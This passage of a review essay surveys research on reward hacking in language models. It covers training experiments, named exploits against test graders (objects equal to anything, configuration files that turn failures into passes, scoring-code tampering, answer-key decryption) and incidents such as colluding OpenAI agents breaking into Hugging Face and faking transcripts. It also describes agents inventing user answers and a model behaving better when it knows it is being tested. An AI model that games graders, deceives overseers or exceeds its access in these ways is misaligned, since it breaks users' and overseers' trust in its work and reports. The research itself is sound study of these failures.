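When the researchers trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, including some hacks that o4-mini produced when it couldn't find a correct answer. These hacks made up about 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200. The models still hardly ever hacked when reinforcement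 learning began, but several learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without the imitation stage, ended with a hack rate of 96.3%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without imitation, ended with a rate of 60.7%.

As hacking became more common, the rate of correct solutions fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it stopped improving in the two models that had learned to hack on their own. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models able to solve the puzzles abandoned legitimate reasoning for exploits that took less effort. The comparison between a and p explains how this can happen on puzzles that aren't especially hard. Rewriting the test works almost every time, while honest attempts sometimes fail, so training keeps favoring the rewrite.

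When the researchers removed the hacks from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's hack rate stayed near zero, and it ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles without hacking. This is the best evidence that the few bad examples caused the hacking in the earlier run.

Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked, even after imitating the same data, and the smaller models hacked less than the larger ones. The researchers suggest that size is one of several factors, but they updated all the parameters of the small models and trained only a small set of added parameters for the larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of the training method. The small models also hacked more when the imitation data contained more hacks, though the final rate did not always change. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hack rate of about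 80% whether hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 examples, and the proportion affected only how soon it got there. In two small Qwen models, the 5% condition also led to a lower final rate.

A model can also get the idea from knowing how its tests work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came from a leaky evaluator that ran the model's files with pytest, a common testing tool. Three exploits could fool it:

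- ending the program early with a code that signals success
- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything
- adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes

The researchers also ran each solution through a strict evaluator that blocked all three exploits, but they never used its result as a reward. The strict evaluator ran each program separately, without pytest, and compared the output text with the expected answer. They counted an attempt as a confirmed hack if its code contained one of the exploits and it passed the leaky evaluator but failed the strict one.

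In one version of the experiment, the system prompt described the exploits. The pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose during training in all four models, while the rate on the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Prompts that told the model not to use the exploits delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it, as one would expect if the instructions lowered h without bringing it to zero. In the other version, the models had learned about the testing environment earlier, from synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention reward hacking. All four again came to pass the leaky evaluator more often than the strict one, mostly by using the three exploits.

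The two Qwen models in the second version sometimes passed the strict evaluator, but mainly by writing out the expected answers for particular test cases. The researchers had designed this evaluator for auditing, but not to catch that exploit. Their experiment shows that training with a flawed grader can teach a model to cheat without teaching it much programming, if the model already knows about the exploits and has few honest solutions. It doesn't show how often the loop starts in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the models about the exploits and chose problems that were hard for them.

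### Blocking exploits during training

During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Coder-Next, a released model, worked as an agent fixing known bugs in real software projects. The projects came from GitHub, a website where developers share code, so the correct fix for each bug was usually available online. Qwen had removed the obvious ways to find it, such as links to the online copy and later versions stored with the project. In the later stages of training, the agent found other ways. It reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded the project's history with general-purpose tools.

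The agent needed the internet to read documentation and install software, so the Qwen team didn't cut it off. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word associated with network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. When the agent trained without this block, it learned by itself to retrieve the correct fixes as it became more capable. When it trained with the block, the team inspected its work and found that hacking had effectively disappeared. The average number of steps it took on a task rose from 50 to 130.

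The increase suggests that the agent learned to work through longer problems when it couldn't look up the answer. But Qwen relied on inspection and did not give a hack rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much honest skill the agent would have failed to learn if the exploit had stayed available. The block is also far from sound. A command that assembled the link from several pieces would presumably get past a rule that matches only the whole link, and a more capable agent might think of this.

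The problem also occurs outside Qwen's training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on a system for training AI agents, describes agents that searched a project's history for the correct fix or downloaded the original code from GitHub. The system's developers hid the history, disabled the commands that read it, and allowed network connections only to approved services. These stricter measures probably leave fewer gaps than Qwen's rule, but they also remove tools that programmers use every day.

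### Whether training teaches more than one trick

A model that has learned only one particular exploit can't use it once the grader is repaired. To test whether training teaches more than that, Khalifa and colleagues gave their puzzle-trained models short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another AI model then judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The proportion judged to be hacks rose from 3% before any of the puzzle training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

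The type of exploit also changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to rewrite the test on the number puzzles, but the hacks on HumanEval mostly consisted of writing the expected answers into the program. The researchers infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy. This supports the capabilities-further thesis's prediction that skill at cheating carries over to new graders. However, the new graders weren't very different. The models received the problems in nearly the same format as the puzzles, again with an editable test file and a statement that only passing the test would earn a reward. The AI judge's verdicts also agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers' verdicts.

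On harder problems from another benchmark, LeetCodeDataset, the proportion was only 10% to 14%. If h and a were the same on both benchmarks, the selection formula would imply a higher proportion on the harder problems. The researchers think exploits were harder to carry out on those problems, but it isn't obvious why it would be harder to write out three expected answers.

Reducing the reward for hacked puzzles during training also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hack less on both benchmarks. The largest reduction lowered its rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Restraint may carry over to other tasks as cheating does, or the model may never have learned to cheat as much because the reward for it was smaller.

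Training may also make a model pay more attention to the grader in general. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on different assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded. They were testing what o3 would do when human instructions conflicted with the grader. It strongly favored the grader, and this tendency grew as training went on.

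## What reasoning models have been caught doing since 2024

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models and faulty graders that researchers had deliberately set up. Since late 2024, people have caught commercial reasoning models cheating on tasks that nobody designed to teach cheating. These cases can show that a behavior occurs, how much skill it takes, and sometimes what triggers it. They are poor evidence about whether cheating is becoming more common, because people publish the striking runs and seldom say how many uneventful ones they reviewed.

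### Chess games and unit tests

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, was also one of the first to be caught reward hacking. Before its release in 2024, it exploited a flaw in OpenAI's systems to get around a test challenge, according to TIME.

Early in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, asked seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. None of them was good enough to win fairly. According to Fortune (2025), they entered their moves through a command line, which also let them change the game's files. In one game, o1-preview was losing and wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces to give itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned. Some models used Stockfish itself to choose their moves.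 The researchers could follow all this because each model had a scratchpad to write in before it moved.

TIME reports that over hundreds of games, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek-R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded, although heavy demand had left it less time to think. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after the researchers prompted them to. o1-preview failed in about five of every six attempts, even though editing a file of chess positions takes little skill compared with what later models did.

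OpenAI's later, stronger models, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat. Palisade's researchers suspect that OpenAI had tightened its guardrails, partly because o1-preview had cheated more often in their preliminary tests than it did later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company blocked this particular kind of setup or made its models more honest in general. The instructions were also loose enough that a model could reasonably take an unwinnable game and access to the files as an invitation to look for a trick, so the experiment is better evidence of resourcefulness than of bad conduct.

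In the system card it published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests in ordinary programming tasks. Usually it hard-coded the values the tests expected, but it also changed tests to match its code's output. It normally wrote a general solution first, ran the tests, debugged the failures and tried again, adding special cases only after several attempts had failed. This was most likely when the tests made conflicting demands or when unusual inputs were hard to handle within a general solution. The special cases took no great skill to write, and the model often labeled them with comments such as "# special case for test XYZ".

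People who tried the model before launch didn't notice the problem, because it is rare in normal use. Anthropic found it with automated classifiers run on training transcripts, and attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's account makes the case more informative than most, since outsiders can usually only guess at what happened in training. The cheating also fits the selection formula, since it came mostly after honest attempts had failed.

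The same document shows that the behavior was easy to miss. Anthropic ran classifiers over the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking. Reading the reasoning is unreliable anyway. In a separate test, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. When the hint imitated an exploitable grader, the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint as the cause.

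### o3 and the scoring code

In June 2025, METR described exploits that a novice programmer could not have written. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring script computed the correct answer, timed o3's program, and compared the program's output with that answer. o3's program searched through the functions that were running, found the answer the script had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the script wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

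On another task, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the script compared it with. Hu and colleagues later deliberately left their leaky evaluator open to the same trick. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that judged its solutions with one that always reported success. But it made little effort to hide any of this. It explained what the code was doing in comments, and METR thought most of the hacks were easy to detect.

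How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. METR's main suggested explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. In the selection formula, seeing the scoring function would raise both a and h. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and o3 worked on them with different supporting software.

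Some of the difference could also come from how METR looked for hacks. On RE-Bench, its researchers first checked suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had turned out to be hacks, and found many more, since a failed hack doesn't produce a high score. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a high score isn't a sign of hacking. For those runs, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious ones for people to review. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model, it found five hacks in total, only two of which turned up with both methods. METR therefore thinks it may have missed a significant amount of hacking.

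It wasn't always clear which runs to count as reward hacking. On one task, the model often assumed that the answers to some contest problems were stored where it could access them, and wrote code to read them, but no answers were stored there. METR counted these runs anyway, because training on tasks that leaked their answers might have instilled the habit.

Loose instructions explain o3's behavior less well than o1-preview's. According to the METR table that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs on a task about speeding up a program, and still did so in 80% of runs when the prompt included "Please do not cheat". Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. People given METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, but METR knows of only one who used the kind of exploit o3 did. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting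 the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

### Finding the answer key

By 2026, some exploits involved more steps. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and its designers encrypted the answers so that an ordinary search wouldn't find them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the test and looked for the answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how the model recognized that it was being evaluated, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic reviewed the runs and, by Rogero's account, found two in which this worked and sixteen in which the model tried and failed.

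To do this, the model had to notice that a question sounded like a test question, guess which test it came from, find the relevant material online and decode it. Good web researchers need these skills, and BrowseComp is designed to measure them, so training a model to do better at the honest task would probably also make it better at the exploit. The test didn't change, but its encryption stopped being adequate once models no longer gave up when a search failed.

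This makes the score worthless, but it is less clear that it was cheating. The model had to find an answer on the web, and the answer was there in encrypted form. Anyone running the test obviously wants the model to do the research, but that rule was unstated, whereas o3 broke much clearer ones.

Calculating a rate from the eighteen attempts also requires counting all the questions the model researched normally. On an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode, METR saw the same model attempt to cheat about 80% of the time.

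### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR and Redwood are AI safety organizations. OpenAI gave the three investigators access but did not pay them.

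The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program and asks it to use one particular vulnerability to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. But for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the intended vulnerability can't be used to get the flag, so OpenAI had unintentionally included impossible tasks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

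Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting those flags would apparently have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag illegitimately. They spent much of the next few days looking for ways to defeat this nonexistent check by altering the target programs, their own records or the grading process.

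The attack grew out of this work. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the most common motive for joining that agents gave in their reasoning was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared resources the group could use.

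A single agent probably could not have done all this. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. The agents recruited for such experiments often had little to lose, because they were running out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have taken the risk even if each cared only about its own score. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had sometimes involved collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

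The agents often recognized that hacking a real company was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its access. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some restraint carried over to a very unfamiliar situation, but it limited the damage only a little and did not stop the attack.

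According to Rogero, OpenAI models in training had exploited an internal system for more than two months before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities they had used and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. Rogero argues that training during those months reinforced working together to find exploits. That seems likely, but confirming it would require a comparison with a model trained without the exploits.

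Some of the agents also tried to alter the transcripts that investigators use as evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts they examined showed a clear interest in tampering with them, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, though subtler ones would have been harder to find. The agents' reasoning behind these fakes was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people.

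The figures for the scale of the incident are probably fairly accurate. The investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors, and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Their account of the motives is less certain. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

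Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more than improving OpenAI's grader. A sound grader would have rejected every flag obtained the wrong way, but the agents attacked Hugging Face because they already believed the grader was stricter than it was. A better grader can prevent exploits from succeeding and still leave a persistent model with an impossible task and a reason to look for weaknesses elsewhere.

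Models other than OpenAI's also cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on such tasks and caught all five cheating.

### Ordinary coding sessions

Most of these cases come from tests, where a model may have reason to treat the task as a game. Rogero points to an August 2026 study of real work, in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own staff.

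An AI judge checked the transcripts for overselling, where an agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review or a check without permission. A second AI model then argued against each finding of severe behavior and could overturn it. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

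In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a program's design and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned a blank 16 times. Each time, the agent made up an answer. It then saved these answers as the user's decisions. The user was confused to find a record of a conversation that had never happened. In other sessions, agents merged code into the main version of a project without authorization, or disabled tests that blocked them.

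This is reward hacking only in a loose sense, because the agents had no score to maximize. The nearest thing to a grader was the user, who often saw only the agent's summary. The agents often reasoned that a change was too small to need the full review process. This suggests haste more than a plan to deceive, but a user who relies on the summary is misled either way.

Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules for agents to break. Agents can't evade review in the many sessions that have no review process. If more people set up such rules, the measured rate could rise without any change in the models. The results also can't be used to rank models, since people used different models for different work.

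### Cases from late 2026

Some of the newer cases involve work that only a person can judge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gives agents the kinds of jobs people post on freelancing websites. Its researchers noticed that an agent might fake a 3D rendering by generating a picture of one, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026). A client who sees only the picture could easily accept it, much as buyers in Wentworth's refrigerator and air conditioner examples miss defects nobody told them to look for. Faking a rendering this way takes very little skill, and it would be useless if clients always asked for the underlying 3D model.

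In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* tested models on unseen programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answers anyway. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database that stores that history, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some models went much further than others.

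The paper argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in leaky training environments, and "not a sign of intelligence". The first claim is plausible, since a habit learned where answers could leak would produce this kind of pointless search. METR saw a similar search when a model looked for contest answers that didn't exist. But a model that had never trained in a leaky environment might also look for an existing fix when stuck, as many programmers would, so we can't tell from the searches alone where the behavior came from. The second claim seems too dismissive, because knowing where a software project might keep old copies of its code takes skill, even if the habit itself may not require much intelligence.

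In another November case, a model seemed to have stopped cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that contain a tempting shortcut, and in most of them the model almost never took it. After a brief look at the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice relied on the model's explanations and assumed the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Its explanations gave numbers slightly different from the ones in the code, and the difference affected what the code did.

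The post also describes an experiment in one environment where the model did cheat fairly often. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the main comparison used a single environment. If the result holds up, a low hack rate in a test that the model can recognize would be weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. The result would also be a small, concrete example of what Yudkowsky warned about, that a system might behave well because it expects someone to be watching.

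Published hack rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on the benchmark that peralice used. IT Brew reports a cheating probability of 11%, the lowest of any model, on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, where other models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. These figures for Claude Opus 5.5 differ by as much as a factor of seven because each benchmark has its own tasks and definition of cheating. A similar difference between a model's published rate and its successor's could therefore come entirely from a change of benchmark. To find out whether cheating is becoming more common, researchers have to give successive models the same tasks and count hacks the same way.

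## Whether more capable models cheat more

Since 2025, several research groups have given many models the same tasks and counted hacks the same way for each, but their results conflict. Rogero reviewed them in September 2026 and concluded that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often.

### How often and how skillfully

How often a model tries to cheat and how well it cheats can change separately. In Palisade's chess games, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and succeeded in 6%. A more skilled model with the same inclinations would also have tried in 37% of games, but nearly all of its attempts might have succeeded. A study that counted only successes would then have found about six times as much cheating by the more skilled model, even though both models tried equally often.

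The evidence on skill consists mostly of examples. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of coding tasks to contradict the instructions. In some versions, one test required a function to return 4 for an input and another required 5 for the same input. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder usually cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also returned objects that count as equal to anything, checked for the exact test they were facing, or wrote functions that counted their calls and gave a different answer the second time. By June 2026, according to Rogero, METR had seen OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

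A model doesn't need to be this inventive to cheat often. GPT-5, with its wide range of methods, cheated 54% of the time on the contradictory versions of larger software tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time, mostly by editing tests.

### The same model before and after reasoning training

Released models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one cheats more than another. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, therefore also compared models with their own earlier versions. They counted an action as a hack if the model's developers or users didn't intend it and it scored highly. Their eight settings offer these opportunities:

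- **Customer service:** the model can leave out the link to a feedback form more often when the customer is hostile.
- **Data entry:** one task file is empty, and the model can make up an answer instead of reporting the problem.
- **Email assistant:** the model can hide an email that recommends replacing it with a better assistant.
- **Sales:** the model can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.
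- **Programming, easy and hard (two settings):** one test expects a wrong output, and the model can write code that passes it anyway.
- **Multiple choice (two settings):** the model can pick a wrong answer, or a misaligned action, that the prompt says will score highly.

These exploits take little skill because the researchers wanted to measure how readily models cheat, including models too weak for a difficult exploit. Every frontier model they tested hacked at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average hacking rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

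The researchers then tested four pairs of open models in which the second model was made by training the first one further. DeepSeek-R1 came from DeepSeek-V3, Magistral 1.2 from Mistral Medium 3, and QwQ-32B from Qwen 2.5 32B. The fourth pair was two versions of OLMo 3, the earlier of which had already learned to imitate the reasoning of R1 and QwQ. In all four pairs, the second model hacked more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, which would raise a hacking rate of 10% to 27%. The second-smallest increase was 56%, for DeepSeek.

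On average, hacking rose in seven of the eight settings. It roughly quadrupled in the three settings the researchers class as coding, which include data entry, and rose by 43% in the other five. All the models had trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks, so the large increase in coding may come from exploits that this training rewarded. The smaller increase elsewhere suggests that something more general carried over, although some of the models had also trained with reward models on other kinds of tasks. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from rewarded exploits rather than the general style of reasoning that the training produces. Some of the increase also came from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on data entry to get a chance to cheat.

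In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, did so in 13.9%. The tasks involve data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files, all of which can be solved honestly. A monitoring program checks the log of each run for six kinds of exploit. In one run, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. It instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps.

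That is a 23-fold difference, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase of 56% from V3 to R1. The two studies used different tasks and different reasoning models. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was also trained to be helpful and harmless, which may have removed some of the cheating. Thaman's overall comparison is probably sound, but his breakdown by type of task is harder to trust. By the paper's description, each model had about 275 scored runs, so 0.6% corresponds to about two exploits by V3. But the paper reports exploits by V3 in all four types of task, which would require at least four.

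Reasoning effort is a cleaner test of capability, because the model's parameters stay the same and only the amount of thinking changes. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested hacked more often at high effort than at low effort, but the effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also hacked less with more thinking in at least one setting. In the sales setting, for example, extra effort made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hack more and the Claude models hack less. The Claude models also hacked at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort. If capability alone caused cheating, more thinking should have had a more consistent effect.

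Size can also matter when the training environment is the same. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that after training in a flawed environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8% of attempts, while base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families hacked in 45% to 50%. In the same paper, Llama 3 8B Instruct was the best at predicting what the grader would accept, with a score of 0.82, but it hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. A model can therefore be better at predicting a grader without exploiting it more. In simpler grid-based games, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that reward hacking persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

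### Comparing released models

In *ImpossibleBench*, models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more on the impossible versions. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of one set of software tasks. The trend reversed within the Claude family, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues defined the cheating rate as the share of impossible tasks that a model passed. Failed attempts to cheat therefore did not count, so part of the general trend could reflect greater skill at cheating.

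*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no clear trend in hacking over time. The researchers gave ten models 154 hard programming problems, let them see and edit most of the tests, and counted a solution as a hack if it hard-coded answers or changed the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability rose, partly because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an unusually high rate. The researchers also tested three commercial coding agents separately. On the problems with fair tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers 2.1% of the time, and another 20.7% of its solutions used heuristics that didn't solve the whole problem. The researchers classed these heuristic solutions as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Under a broader definition that included them, Claude Code's rate would have been about ten times as high.

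Thaman's results for 13 models suggest that overall capability explains little of the variation in cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in 11.8% of runs. Thaman emphasizes that models trained mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more than others from the same company. For Anthropic, he compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an exploit rate of 3.9%, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a rate of 0%. But both models can reason at length, so the difference could just as well be due to Anthropic's later training reducing cheating.

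In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis that found more cheating in newer models. Jain used benchmarks built from real bugs whose fixes are public. He compared each model's score in an ordinary environment with its score after Cursor had removed the project's history and restricted internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point, while Opus 4.8 at its highest effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. The loss didn't rise steadily with reasoning effort. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at maximum.

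The size of the loss doesn't show how often a model cheats. An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Those runs earned about 55 of its 87 points, but removing access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have fixed most of those bugs without looking anything up. Opus 4.6 might also have retrieved many fixes it didn't need, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) says it cheated frequently on MirrorCode. Its small loss in Cursor's test therefore doesn't show that it rarely cheats.

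Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells coding tools and Jain recommends benchmarks based on private code, such as Cursor's own. But the company reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate access to online documentation. As with BrowseComp, it is also debatable whether looking up a public answer counts as cheating.

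### A gap that includes unfinished work

The main evidence that capability reduces reward hacking comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. Their agents built 30 programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Held-out tests then combined those features in ways the written specification required. For a program c, the researchers defined the reward hacking gap as

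Δ(c) = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

Nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests. More capable models passed more of the held-out tests, so the gap between their scores on the two sets was smaller. The gap also grew with the length of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

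A gap between visible and held-out test scores can come from deliberate cheating. An agent that was supposed to build a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, instead wrote 2,900 lines that stored the expected output for each visible test. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the run selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

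Even the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. A database that handled each type of query correctly, but failed when a query combined several types, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the most common kind of failure and say it isn't deliberate. Weaker models failed this way more often, and deliberate exploits were rare overall. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps mainly because they finish more of the work. This doesn't contradict the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that stronger models generally cheat more when honest success is impossible.

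The systematic studies compare as follows.

| Study | Task | What counts as a hack | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Eight settings, three of them coding | Unintended action that scores highly | Frontier models and four before-and-after pairs | 32% to 170% relative increase after further training |
| Zhong and colleagues | Coding tasks with impossible tests | Passing the tests | Eight | Generally rises with capability, but newer Claude models cheat less than Sonnet 3.7 |
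| Gabor and colleagues | 154 hard programming problems | Hard-coding answers or changing tests | Ten, in the main comparison | No clear trend over time; falls among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Thaman | Multi-step technical work | Any of six logged types of exploit | 13 | 0% to 13.9%; generally higher after training focused on reasoning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Building 30 programs | Visible score minus held-out score | Three coding agents with various models | Gap shrinks with capability and grows with program length |
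| Jain | Real bugs with public fixes | Loss of score when access to fixes is blocked | Claude, GPT and Cursor models | Loss grows in newer Claude models and is generally smaller in GPT models |

Averaging these results would make no sense. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, also advises against combining hack rates and doesn't infer any general effect of scale from them. It recommends that researchers report how they decided what counted as an exploit, whether models could see the tests or scoring code, and whether the behavior continued after the loophole was closed.

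### Harder tasks and fixed benchmarks

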